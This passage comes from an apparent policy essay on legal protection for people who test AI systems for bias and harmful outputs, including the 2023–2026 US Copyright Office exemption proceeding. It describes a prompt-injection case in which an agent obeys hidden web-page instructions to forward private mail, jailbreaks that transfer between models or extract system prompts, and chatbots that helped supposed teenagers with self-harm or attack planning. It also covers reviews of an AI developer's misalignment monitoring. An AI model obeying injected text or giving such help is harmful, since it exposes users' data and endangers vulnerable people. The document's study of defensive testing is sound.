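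1. Add the two z values and square the result: (1.960 + 0.842)² ≈ 7.85.
2. Work out how much chance variation the two rates carry: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.4071.
3. Square the gap: 0.03² = 0.0009.
4. Combine them: 7.85 × 0.4071 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,550.

B therefore needs about 3,550 applications per group, or 7,100 in total. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applications needed, while a gap of ten points (30% against 20%) needs only about 290 per group. If the company suspended B after 200 applications in total, B could reliably detect only a fall from 30% to about 14% or lower.

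B could reduce the number by sending each application twice, under a man's name and a woman's, and looking at the pairs that get different answers. If only the man gets a call-back in 6 of every 100 pairs and only the woman in 3, about 780 pairs are enough to detect the difference. But a company can spot near-identical applications more easily, and B would need more applications to study race and age as well as sex.

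Sending this many applications can break a product's rules even if each one is harmless. Suppose a job site allows one account per person and 50 applications a day. If B followed those rules, sending 7,100 applications would take 142 days, and the company might change the model in that time. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of a hosted model generally can't see which version they have. B could therefore end up averaging the results of two different models.

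Opening more accounts to continue testing can make a researcher look like a fraudster. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, gave an example at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). A company suspends a researcher who is studying discrimination, and its terms allow only one account per user. To continue, the researcher registers again with a new email address, credit card and internet address.

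Companies have legitimate reasons for such rules. Steven Englund, a lawyer for film, music, news and video-game trade groups, told the hearing that limits on accounts and query rates divide a system's capacity among its users, and that people who exceed them may be taking capacity from others. This is a fair objection to 7,100 free applications, but a weaker one when testers pay for each query, as they generally do when they use a company's API. Testing conflicts most with the rules of finished products, such as job sites, that expect each account to belong to one real person.

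Some safety flaws can be shown without numbers like these. If a chatbot encourages a supposed 15-year-old to self-harm, C may need only one transcript. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from incidents a developer can't accept even once to errors that matter only in bulk. One junk email that gets past a spam filter is hardly worth reporting, because everyone expects the filter to miss some, but an easy way to get any email past it is worth reporting. Bias testing therefore differs from most other testing, including much harmful-output testing, because it needs a large number of results.

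### Repairs and copies

A company that fixes a flaw in ordinary software can repeat the researcher's demonstration to check that it no longer works. According to Cattell and colleagues, fixing a flaw in an AI model may require the company to retrain the model, change its design or redefine its purpose, and there may be no clear line between a working state and a faulty one.

Some security flaws are also just as hard to fix. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a field meant for a name or a search term, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by writing queries that always treat the field's contents as data. In prompt injection, a similar attack, someone puts instructions into text that a language model reads. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National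 Cyber Security Centre, that this attack may never have a complete fix, because the model only predicts the next piece of text and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Publishing a flaw that nobody can patch may be dangerous, whether it is a security flaw or a safety flaw.

Flaws also spread in different ways. Software products that share faulty code share the flaw, which the CVE Program lists under a single catalogue number for all of them. Jailbreaks can spread between models from different companies. Andy Zou and colleagues, in a 2023 paper cited in the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*, found that strings of text they had developed against freely downloadable models also worked on commercial chatbots. Bias is harder to predict because it depends on the training data and on how each employer sets up the tool, so B would have to repeat the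 test for each product.

### Hard cases

Suppose an AI agent with access to someone's mailbox reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the latest messages, and the agent obeys. This looks like a security flaw, because the owner has lost confidential data to an attacker. But NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, considers a model's susceptibility to hostile input a statistical property that application designers should allow for, not a vulnerability in the CVE catalogue's sense. Minutes of the CVE Board record a similar view from its AI working group, that most problems arise in applications and not in models, although the group's draft guidance does cover prompt injection. The incident can still count as a security flaw on these views if the flaw lies in the application, which gave one agent access to both a private mailbox and untrusted web pages. There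 is also a safety flaw, because an agent that obeys whatever it reads can do damage without an attacker, for example by following outdated instructions on a help page to delete a folder.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues treat an attacker bypassing a model's safety filters as a security matter. The CVE Program advises against listing the ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection methods, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault of its own. Safety training is imperfect, so a jailbreak that only produces offensive text probably doesn't belong in the CVE catalogue, though a company could argue that its refusals are a "security policy". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by listing deliberate misuse separately from information security and unintended behaviour. Under the definitions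 used here, a jailbreak is both a security flaw and a safety flaw, because the method resembles an attack and the result is harmful output.

When a model reveals someone's phone number from its training data, that can also be either a safety flaw or a security flaw. NVIDIA groups memorised data with bias, outside the catalogue's definition, while Lin and colleagues count the deliberate recovery of training data as a security attack. A stranger who extracts the number on purpose breaches its owner's confidentiality. But the model might also give the number to a user looking for a plumber, in which case the owner gets unwanted calls even though no one attacked the system.

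The other two cases are safety flaws only. A biased credit score exposes no data and gives nobody unauthorised access, and the lender's system may be working as intended. The same is true of a chatbot that spends weeks agreeing with a user who believes the neighbours are broadcasting their thoughts. Brundage and colleagues would probably put this under "emergent social phenomena", their heading for risks such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. A single transcript may be weak evidence of this flaw, because the harm comes from repetition.

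This overlap is a practical problem because the copyright exemption and the charging policy both require that the researcher work "solely" to find or fix a security flaw, but someone who probes a chatbot with hostile prompts often can't know whether the next answer will be a slur or a stranger's address. Josh Harguess of the security firm Cranium AI told the 2024 U.S. Copyright Office hearing that red teaming, which means testing a system as an adversary or difficult user would, turns up both kinds of problem. The Register of Copyrights reached a similar view from the studies in the record. One study tried jailbreaks on 13 uses that OpenAI's policy forbade, including malware and hate speech, and its methods did not seem to vary much with the goal. The Copyright Office therefore considered "AI trustworthiness research", the proceeding's name for testing AI for bias, harmful outputs and similar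 failures, as one broad category, although it recommended against the proposed exemption for other reasons.

### Are "bias" and "harm" too contested to protect?

Everyone agrees that a chatbot is flawed if it gives one customer's records to another, but people often disagree about whether a model is biased. Two opponents of the exemption, organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, told the U.S. Copyright Office that the supporters' stated purposes were "effectively without any limit at all". David Taylor, who represents one of them, added at the hearing that the Office had examples of what "harm" meant when it considered security research, but had none this time.

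This argument has some merit. The 13 forbidden uses in the jailbreak study also included political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, and a chatbot can give a legal opinion without hurting anyone. Geiger replied to the U.S. Copyright Office that an international standard and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, define "trustworthiness". But that definition includes reliability, or working correctly under the expected conditions of use, so it seems to cover almost any malfunction.

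Clearer drafting would not settle what bias is, because people can agree on the figures and still disagree about what fairness requires. For example, a lender might use a credit score that sorts applicants into high and low risk, and refuse everyone rated high risk. In both group X and group Y, 30% of high-risk applicants would default, as would 5% of low-risk applicants. The lender can reasonably call this fair, because a given rating means the same thing for everyone. But if 10% of group X and 20% of group Y would default overall, the score must rate 200 of every 1,000 applicants in X as high risk, and 600 of every 1,000 in Y. The lender would then refuse 140 of the 900 people in X who would have repaid (16%), and 420 of the 800 in Y (53%). A critic can reasonably call this unfair, because reliable borrowers in Y are more than three times as likely to be refused.

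Politics makes the disagreement worse. The petition that began the copyright proceeding was about biases that aggravate "systemic issues related to race, gender, ethnicity". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and his order treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of distortion. Changes that one side makes to correct bias may therefore look like bias to the other. If officials had to find a model biased before protecting the person who tested it, the protection might change with each administration.

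The law can protect the testing without endorsing the result. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, recommended covering "good-faith testing or investigation of bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". That wording would protect a tester whether or not they find bias. It would also apply equally to someone who checks whether a model marks down Black loan applicants and someone who checks whether it flatters one party's politicians. Both would probably change one detail in a prompt and compare the answers. A court would have to ask what the tester was trying to measure and how carefully, but it would not have to choose between a lender's idea of fairness and a critic's.

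Security research already allows for disagreement about what counts as a flaw. The CVE Program expects such disagreement, has a procedure for disputes and labels contested entries as disputed. A researcher whose report it rejects has still done security research. The programme also accepts that standards change. Sending data unencrypted, for example, was once normal but became a recognised weakness as attitudes changed.

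This answers the objection about endorsing conclusions better than the one about breadth. NTIA's wording also requires the tester to use the findings primarily to promote the system's "trustworthiness", and a company could argue that a misleading report does the opposite. That argument would sometimes be hard to settle. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report of bias may be biased in ways outsiders can't detect, and that a company may reject a valid report on statistical grounds nobody else can check.

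"Harmful outputs" also needs some limit. Longpre and colleagues would extend the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research to attempts to elicit behaviour that the company's own usage policy normally disallows. That standard is fairly definite, but it lets the company decide which behaviour counts, and a hiring tool's usage policy is unlikely to mention bias in the tool itself. For bias, a drafter could use the traits that discrimination law already names, such as race, sex and age, but there is no equally convenient list for harmful outputs.

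### Which differences should matter to the law

Testers of safety flaws should not get less protection just because those flaws need no attacker. If anything, this strengthens the case for protecting them, because the harm is already happening while they test. Whether a test exceeds permitted access matters mainly for deciding whether a safe harbour should cover hacking charges, as A needs, or contract claims, as B needs.

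What a tester publishes and whom they warn first should depend on how easily the flaw can be fixed and how far it spreads, but neither factor is a good reason to forbid the test. Finding a flaw that can't be fixed is still useful, because a company can stop using the system for a task it does badly. David C gives similar advice about prompt injection, saying that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

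Disagreement about bias and harm is a reason to define the protected purpose carefully and to judge good faith by the tester's conduct rather than by whether the tester was right.

The strongest case for different terms is sample size. A rule that protected only small tests, or only tests from a single account, would suit most security research but make B's work impossible. Drafters could avoid this without separate rules for safety and security by allowing testers as many queries as they need to establish the flaw, which would let A take one record and B send 7,100 applications.

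## The argument for extending protection

Even if bias testing and harmful-output testing deserve as much legal protection as security testing, it doesn't follow that anyone should have more than they have now. A safe harbour takes away some of a company's power to decide who examines its products and how, so supporters need a positive case for it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Outside testers find serious flaws that companies miss or do not publish.
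2. The risk of a lawsuit or a closed account deters some of these testers.
3. Protection would reduce that deterrence.
4. The cost in misuse would be acceptable.

The fourth premise depends on how people might abuse a safe harbour, which is a separate question. Of the other three, the first has the best evidence and the third has hardly any.

### What outside testers have found

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test much like Tester C's. Its researchers posed to ChatGPT as three 13-year-olds, who asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs or alcohol. Each persona sent 20 prewritten prompts. Vilcarino (2025) reported in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* that ChatGPT gave harmful advice about half the time. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of such tests, 44% of the replies to the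 self-harm persona were harmful, and these included a suicide plan.

The CCDH ran a larger test with CNN in March 2026, using accounts for two invented 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland. Researchers asked 10 popular chatbots for help in 18 scenarios about planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that eight of the 10 would help and that only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that the test produced more than 700 responses and that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in almost every exchange.

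The 2026 test broke the terms of any company that requires accurate registration details, and the 2025 test probably did too. Giving the false age only in conversation would have avoided the breach, but would not have tested safeguards that rely on the account's recorded age. Ethics boards seem to restrict such tests less than the companies' terms do. The board at Boston Children's Hospital exempted a similar study, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, because it had no human participants.

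Recent studies of hiring bias mostly did not require researchers to do anything forbidden. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight widely used AI platforms with matched fictitious résumés. Some marked candidates down for signs of race or gender, and others were inconsistent across jobs and identities. In a second experiment, several platforms that had looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. They treated candidates alike partly because they were not really assessing them, and a company that measured only bias could easily miss this failure.

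Invented résumés are ordinary input for a general chatbot, so Webster probably broke no rules unless he automated the queries on a consumer account. Researchers who pay for API access can run much larger tests within the terms. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

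But both studies tested general models, while Tester B suspects bias in a finished product that employers buy. The vendor may have added its own instructions, filters and cut-off scores, and any of these could create or remove a bias. Researchers may be studying the systems they can reach without trouble instead of the ones employers use to decide who gets an interview.

It is harder to show that the companies had missed these flaws. Outsiders usually can't tell what a company already knew because, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), developers do not release reproducible evaluations. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an internal Amazon recruiting tool that had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon knew about the flaw before the public, which learned of it from a journalist in 2018.

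Companies may also lack the right staff to find some flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics. However, a campaign group like the CCDH has a reason to want striking results, and the review of youth suicide tests found that chatbots had become much better at responding to explicit statements of suicidal intent. The first premise is therefore right about serious flaws, but only probably right that companies miss them.

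### Whether invited evaluators already do the work

Companies can reply that they already give outsiders access on agreed terms, and that this access is better than any anonymous tester could get. The reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, are good evidence for this reply but also show its limits.

In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report on catastrophic risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, examined the claim that models acting against their makers' intentions posed little risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples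 that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outside tester with an ordinary account could not have found this out, even with a safe harbour. The invitation also did not stop METR from reaching its own conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

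Still, a company that holds a veto can use it next time, and readers may never learn of a review it blocked. The terms have varied considerably within a few months. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, it worked unpaid, had API access for 10 business days, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before signing off on the final text. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a veto.

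Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information and used it heavily in the first results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still give its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds but agrees that the risk was low. METR's assessment was independent, but readers have to trust its judgement on evidence they can't see. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards on that basis. By contrast, anyone who doubts a published bias test can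 run the same prompts.

For Testers B and C, the bigger problem is scope. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that also involved Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered AI agents used inside the companies. METR may do this work very well without anyone checking whether a hiring tool gives women lower scores.

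A company also chooses whom to invite. Anthropic sensibly wants evaluators with expertise and no financial stake in the company, but a hostile campaign group could meet both conditions and still might not be invited. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper auditing by invited experts, accept that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments, and they also recommend targeted safe harbours. Uninvited evaluators can study questions the company would prefer to avoid, although questions that need inside access still require invited ones.

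### Evidence that risk deters testers

In March 2024 researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing, and more than 350 people signed it. The letter said that fear of legal action was discouraging independent research. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the organisers added that companies often gave little explanation for suspending accounts and offered no formal appeal. A researcher who needs the same account for other work might avoid a test simply because it could lead to a suspension.

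The letter's signatures show that many people in the field share the worry, but not how much research it has stopped. A measured loss of research would be stronger evidence, because signing took little effort, the signatories included advocates as well as researchers, and many stood to benefit from what the letter asked for.

Reported suspensions are better evidence, because they show that companies do impose penalties. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) describes a researcher who said that an AI model readily created copyrighted images. The model's owner closed the researcher's account, and then the new accounts the researcher opened. It also added a warning to its terms for users whose deliberate infringement costs it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning is about infringement,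 not research, but someone testing whether a model infringes might still worry that it applies to them. Nobody seems to have counted such suspensions, so their likelihood is unknown.

The closest thing to a measured loss is an experiment that researchers scaled back. In a footnote to a 2024 paper on jailbreaking chatbots, which the same memorandum quotes, Deng, Liu, Li and colleagues said they "only conducted a small experiment" because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. But they still published the paper, and the rate limits alone might have kept the experiment small.

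No survey appears to have asked a representative group of AI researchers how many tests they had dropped or cut back. Longpre (2024), one of the letter's organisers, gave an impression based on conversations in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*: researchers without connections to the leading companies feared losing their accounts, and some worried about their chances of working at those companies later. An advocate's impression can't establish how common these fears are, but it suggests who is most easily deterred.

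Security research has a longer record of legal threats. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on weaknesses in digital music protection after the recording industry warned that publishing it could bring legal action under the copyright law that contains Section 1201. They presented the paper four months later, and the industry said it had never meant to sue. In a 2016 survey of more than 400 security researchers by a group that NTIA convened, 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The question was about reporting flaws rather than finding them, and bias testers face somewhat different threats, but the result still makes it likely that legal fear changes what researchers do.

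Sceptics point out that companies have sued very few testers. There seems to be no reported case of an AI company suing someone over a bias or harmful-output test. OpenAI did accuse *The New York Times* of hacking over how the newspaper had tested ChatGPT, but in its defence against the newspaper's copyright suit. A clearer example comes from social media, where X Corp. sued two non-profits over scraped tweets. The lawsuit did not stop one of them, the CCDH, from publishing both of its chatbot tests while the dispute was still in the courts.

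But the CCDH has lawyers and donors, while Webster describes himself as an independent researcher. A lack of lawsuits could mean either that the risk is low or that cautious people avoid the tests most likely to get them sued. The Hacking Policy Council and its academic allies noted that the Copyright Office had not required lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters as proof of harm when it considered related exemptions.

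On this evidence, deterrence is probably real, but its size is unknown. It is likely greatest for people without institutional backing and for tests that need many accounts or repeated jailbreaks.

### Whether protection would change what testers do

Protection can reduce deterrence only if it covers what testers fear. A law that stopped the vendor from suing B would still let the vendor close B's account. Neither that law nor a promise to keep the account open could make the vendor hire B later.

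A written rule may matter most to the university lawyers who advise testers, but its effect on them is hard to measure because projects they discourage early leave no record.

Supporters often point to security research, which has safe harbours and is very active. But security research also has established reporting channels and money. Longpre put Google's yearly payments for reported flaws at more than $12 million. Legal protection may have helped security research grow, but the comparison can't show how much of the growth it caused.

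OpenAI widened its promise to researchers to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal for company safe harbours. A better way to measure the effect of such promises would be to compare the number of outside tests of OpenAI's models before and after the change with the number for its competitors, but no such comparison seems to exist.

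One argument for the third premise that doesn't depend on such data is that account bans and legal threats work best on people who care about following rules. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can open another account under another name, while a researcher with an employer and a reputation may stop at the first warning. The letter's organisers describe an asymmetry in which honest researchers avoid investigating the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. If they are right, removing the threat would mainly affect the researchers, though how many extra tests would follow is still a guess.

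### Noise and misleading claims

More testing would also mean more bad testing, and companies would bear much of the burden. Their staff have to read reports that turn out to be wrong. A company can lose customers over a headline about a biased model long before anyone checks the method. Testers also have a lot of freedom to choose the prompts and decide which answers count as harmful.

A safe harbour need not require companies to read every report, and it need not protect testers who knowingly publish false results. Companies already face many poor tests that break no rules. The current rules may even make bias claims less reliable by limiting how much data testers can collect.

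Suppose, as before, that a hiring tool really leads to call-backs for 30% of men and 27% of equally qualified women, and that the vendor stops B after 100 applications from each group. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the observed gap, is √(0.4071 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 × 6.4 ≈ 12.5 points. A significant result would therefore exaggerate the true gap of three points at least fourfold, and about one such result in ten would show a bias against men. With 3,550 applications from each group, a gap of about 2.1 points would be significant.

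When a vendor suspends testers early, they have smaller samples, so any damaging claim they publish is more likely to be badly wrong. This argument applies only to testers who would use a larger sample if they could. Others may report only the five worst answers out of a thousand, so companies have a fair case for making protection depend on publishing the method and all the results.

### Testers who pose as renters and job applicants

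The legal idea of good-faith security research comes from hacking. An outsider gets past a barrier, tells the owner about the weakness and helps repair it. B's test has little in common with this and is much closer to a method that American civil-rights groups have used for decades. In that method, two people who differ in race but otherwise present themselves alike ask about the same home or job and compare the answers.

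In 1978 Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, asked Havens Realty about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. Neither wanted to rent one, because they were working as testers for a fair-housing group, Housing Opportunities Made Equal. The company repeatedly told Coleman that it had no apartments and told Willis that it did. Coleman, Willis and the group sued, and the company argued that people who had never wanted to rent had lost nothing.

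In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether testers who pose as renters to detect discrimination can sue. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires an actual injury. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court held that this gave Coleman, a Black tester, a legal right to a truthful answer, so the false one injured her even though she may have expected it and did not intend to rent. Willis, a white tester, had been told the truth and could not sue on that ground. The fair-housing group that employed them could sue if Havens's conduct had impaired its counselling and referral services.

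Other courts have accepted testers in related settings. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court let two testers sue for employment discrimination over a job they had not really wanted. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), a case about television reporters who posed as patients, the same court said that people who pose as home buyers to gather evidence of discrimination are not trespassers. The remark was not needed to decide the case, but it helps B because hacking law borrows so much from the idea of trespass. Congress has also supported testing through a programme set up in 1987 that funds private fair-housing groups.

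Economists turned the method into large experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received about 50% more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, far more than B's 7,100. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* follows their design closely.

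Civil-rights testing is a better model for bias testing than hacking is, partly because it treats a false identity as a normal part of the method and not as a sign of fraud. Security researchers normally give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish, but civil-rights testers don't warn a landlord they are coming, because the landlord could behave well just for that week. They work for the people a business turns away, as B does, and may take their results to court.

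The legal fit is weaker. *Havens* lets some testers sue, but it does not stop anyone from suing them. It also depended on the wording of one statute, and in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) the Supreme Court called it "an unusual case" that it had been careful not to extend. B's several thousand applicants do not exist, so they can't be injured as Coleman was by receiving a false answer. B also has to accept the site's terms before sending the first application, as the researchers in *Sandvig* would have had to do, whereas Coleman could walk into a rental office without signing anything.

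The tradition offers Tester C even less support. It supports C's posing as a 15-year-old, but no law comparable to the Fair Housing Act gives an adult who does this a right to a safe answer from a chatbot.

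## The request for a copyright-law exemption, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 supporters of a safe harbour asked the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks, for people who test AI systems for bias and harmful outputs. The resulting proceeding is the only formal one in which a US authority has ruled on whether to give these testers a protection that security researchers already have.

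In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended against the exemption. She called the research "socially important" and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that the testers were probably not bypassing digital locks, so they were probably not breaking the law the exemption would have covered.

### What petitioners have to prove

Congress set up the process, which takes place every three years, because a House committee feared that a flat ban would stop people from using copyrighted works in lawful ways. Supporters and opponents submit written comments in three rounds and argue at public hearings. The Register must consult NTIA and respond to its views before making a recommendation to the Librarian.

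Perlmutter described the legal test in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). It has four parts:

1. Copyright protects at least some of the works in question.
2. The use people want to make of them is likely to be noninfringing, for example because it is fair use.
3. The ban on bypassing locks causes the difficulty they complain of.
4. The ban harms these uses now, or probably will within three years.

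Supporters have to show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. The Office does not resolve doubts about fair use in their favour. The harm must also be concrete and measurable, so inconvenience to a few users is not enough. The Register judges harm by weighing several statutory factors, including the effects on research and on the market for the works.

The third part decided this case. A contract that forbids testing may stop a lot of good research, but the Librarian cannot release anyone from a contract. The supporters therefore had to show that Section 1201, and not just the companies' terms of service, was stopping them.

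### From bias to "trustworthiness"

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition in the summer of 2023, asking for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases", and to share the methods and results. Weiss wanted the exemption to include measures against misuse but proposed no wording, and did not take part in the hearing.

The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and OpenPolicy made most of the argument in the first round. They thought bias was too narrow a purpose, since a researcher might also want to know whether a model produces sexual images or copies protected works. They also pointed out that the existing exemption for security research might not cover such tests. Weiss endorsed the wider version of the proposed exemption.

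Academic researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined in the last round of comments. They suggested replacing the Council's term for the work, "alignment" research, with "trustworthiness" research, which they considered a broader and more common term. The Council adopted it.

The Council's draft closely followed the security exemption. Testers would have to work in a setting designed to avoid harm, use the results primarily to make the AI system more trustworthy, and accept liability under other laws. The draft also copied the access condition, under which a tester needs either a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation. This was a strange condition to keep, because supporters mainly complained that operators of hosted chatbots would not authorise their tests.

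### What the Justice Department and NTIA recommended

The Justice Department supported the research but did not quite endorse the petition. John Lynch, head of the computer-crime section of its Criminal Division, wrote to the Office on April 15, 2024, two days before the hearing on AI. In passages quoted by NTIA (2024), he compared research on bias and harmful outputs to computer security research and said it could serve a "similar, critical, role".

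Lynch asked the Office to consider making clear that the security exemption covers good-faith security research on AI systems. Lynch also asked it to look for the best way of extending the current exemptions, by clarification or amendment, to good-faith studies of bias and of other outputs that are harmful or illegal. In the quoted passages, Lynch proposed no wording, set no condition except good faith, and conceded that the current exemption may be too narrow for research outside security.

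Senator Mark Warner of Virginia sent a letter in May 2024 that also supported AI research beyond security.

NTIA was more definite, and in September 2024 it recommended an exemption based on the Council's draft, with the same conditions on purpose, harm and use of the results. But it removed the access condition because most of the research supporters had described took place without the operator's permission. It also defined AI broadly enough to include systems that only make predictions or recommendations. That would help Tester B, whose hiring tool may rank applicants without generating any text.

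This recommendation depended on whether testers bypass anything that counts as a digital lock. If they do, NTIA wanted the Office to grant the exemption; if not, it wanted the Office to say so explicitly, because legal uncertainty was itself discouraging research. As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption to include at least some bias and harmful outputs. Lynch's doubts about the breadth of that exemption make the fallback look optimistic.

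NTIA concluded that account requirements and limits on query rates were probably not digital locks. If they were, anyone who opened a new account after a suspension might violate Section 1201, and an ordinary dispute between a website and its user could become a criminal matter. NTIA cited *Van Buren* and *Sandvig*, in which judges worried about the same result under the CFAA.

It did think that some jailbreaks bypass a lock. Its example was a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its model, which may be a copyrighted work. If the company has trained the model not to reveal them, a tester who extracts them with a jailbreak has bypassed a control on access to that work.

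### The opponents' case

Opposing comments came from the two licensors of copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, a trade association for app developers called ACT, and a coalition of film, music, news and video-game trade groups.

They first objected that the class was too broad. The Council's draft covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates", and manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so someone might break the encryption that protects films and claim to be testing the television's AI. Steven Englund, the trade groups' lawyer, told the hearing that the exemption could reach "any computer under the sun". This was a fair criticism of the draft, though narrower wording could have addressed it.

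Their next objection was harder to answer. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the trade groups said the supporters had not identified the locks protecting AI models or explained how testers would get past them. The disc licensors added that nobody had proposed to break a password, and that avoiding a chatbot's safety filter gives a person no additional access to the underlying software.

The opponents thought contracts were the real obstacle. If fear of breaking a company's terms was stopping projects, Englund said, "nothing else is going to matter", because the Office could not protect researchers from contract claims. NTIA replied that Section 1201 can still do harm as a second legal threat, since violating it may carry a much higher penalty than breaching a contract. The Register had accepted similar reasoning about security research in 2021. But this argument holds only if the tests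 might violate Section 1201.

Finally, the trade groups called the petition a "back-door mechanism to create new law" while Congress and federal agencies were still working on AI. This was their weakest argument, because Congress designed the exemption process to respond to new technology every three years, and an exemption would have expired on the same schedule.

The supporters responded with a list of three kinds of control that testers might bypass: account requirements, rate limits and safeguards against harmful output. They also asked the Office to say clearly if it did not consider these digital locks. They would therefore get part of what they wanted even if the Office refused the exemption for that reason.

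### How the Register narrowed the request

Perlmutter accepted "AI trustworthiness research" as a single category, but otherwise narrowed the request to what the evidence covered. The table shows how the proposal changed.

| | Systems covered | Purpose | Condition on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss's petition | Generative AI models | Researching bias | None proposed |
| Hacking Policy Council's draft | Programs on any device or network where an AI system operates | Testing for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs | Lawfully acquired device, or operator's authorisation |
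| NTIA's draft | Computer programs, for research on any AI system | As in the Council's draft | None |
| Class the Register assessed | Programs that form part of hosted generative AI systems | Trustworthiness research | Considered only testing without the operator's authorisation |

She left out AI that does not generate content because supporters had given no specific example of Section 1201 hindering research on it. She also left out devices and downloadable models, because the studies in the record concerned hosted services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Longpre and colleagues had themselves written that outside research concentrates on Meta's downloadable models, because researchers can test those on their own machines without risking the loss of an account.

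HackerOne raised the case of an AI system that one company owns and another runs, which is how many employers use hiring software. Perlmutter set the case aside because HackerOne offered no evidence about it. It might have been worth developing, since it is one of the few in which testers could still need an exemption after the operator consents.

She then applied the legal test to the narrowed class. Copyright probably protected some of the programs, such as those that run the user interface, filter prompts or enforce usage limits. It was less clear whether testers ever accessed these programs. Someone typing into a chat window may interact only with software that passes messages to the model, and it is an open question whether copyright protects the model itself.

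The supporters did better on fair use. Perlmutter doubted that testers were infringing at all, but found that if they were, all four fair-use factors would favour them. A test produces information about how a program behaves, uses functional code more than creative expression, copies little and does not replace the product. NTIA had added that damage to a product's reputation does not count in this analysis. A company therefore has no copyright complaint if it loses sales because a report shows its model is biased.

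### Accounts, rate limits and guardrails

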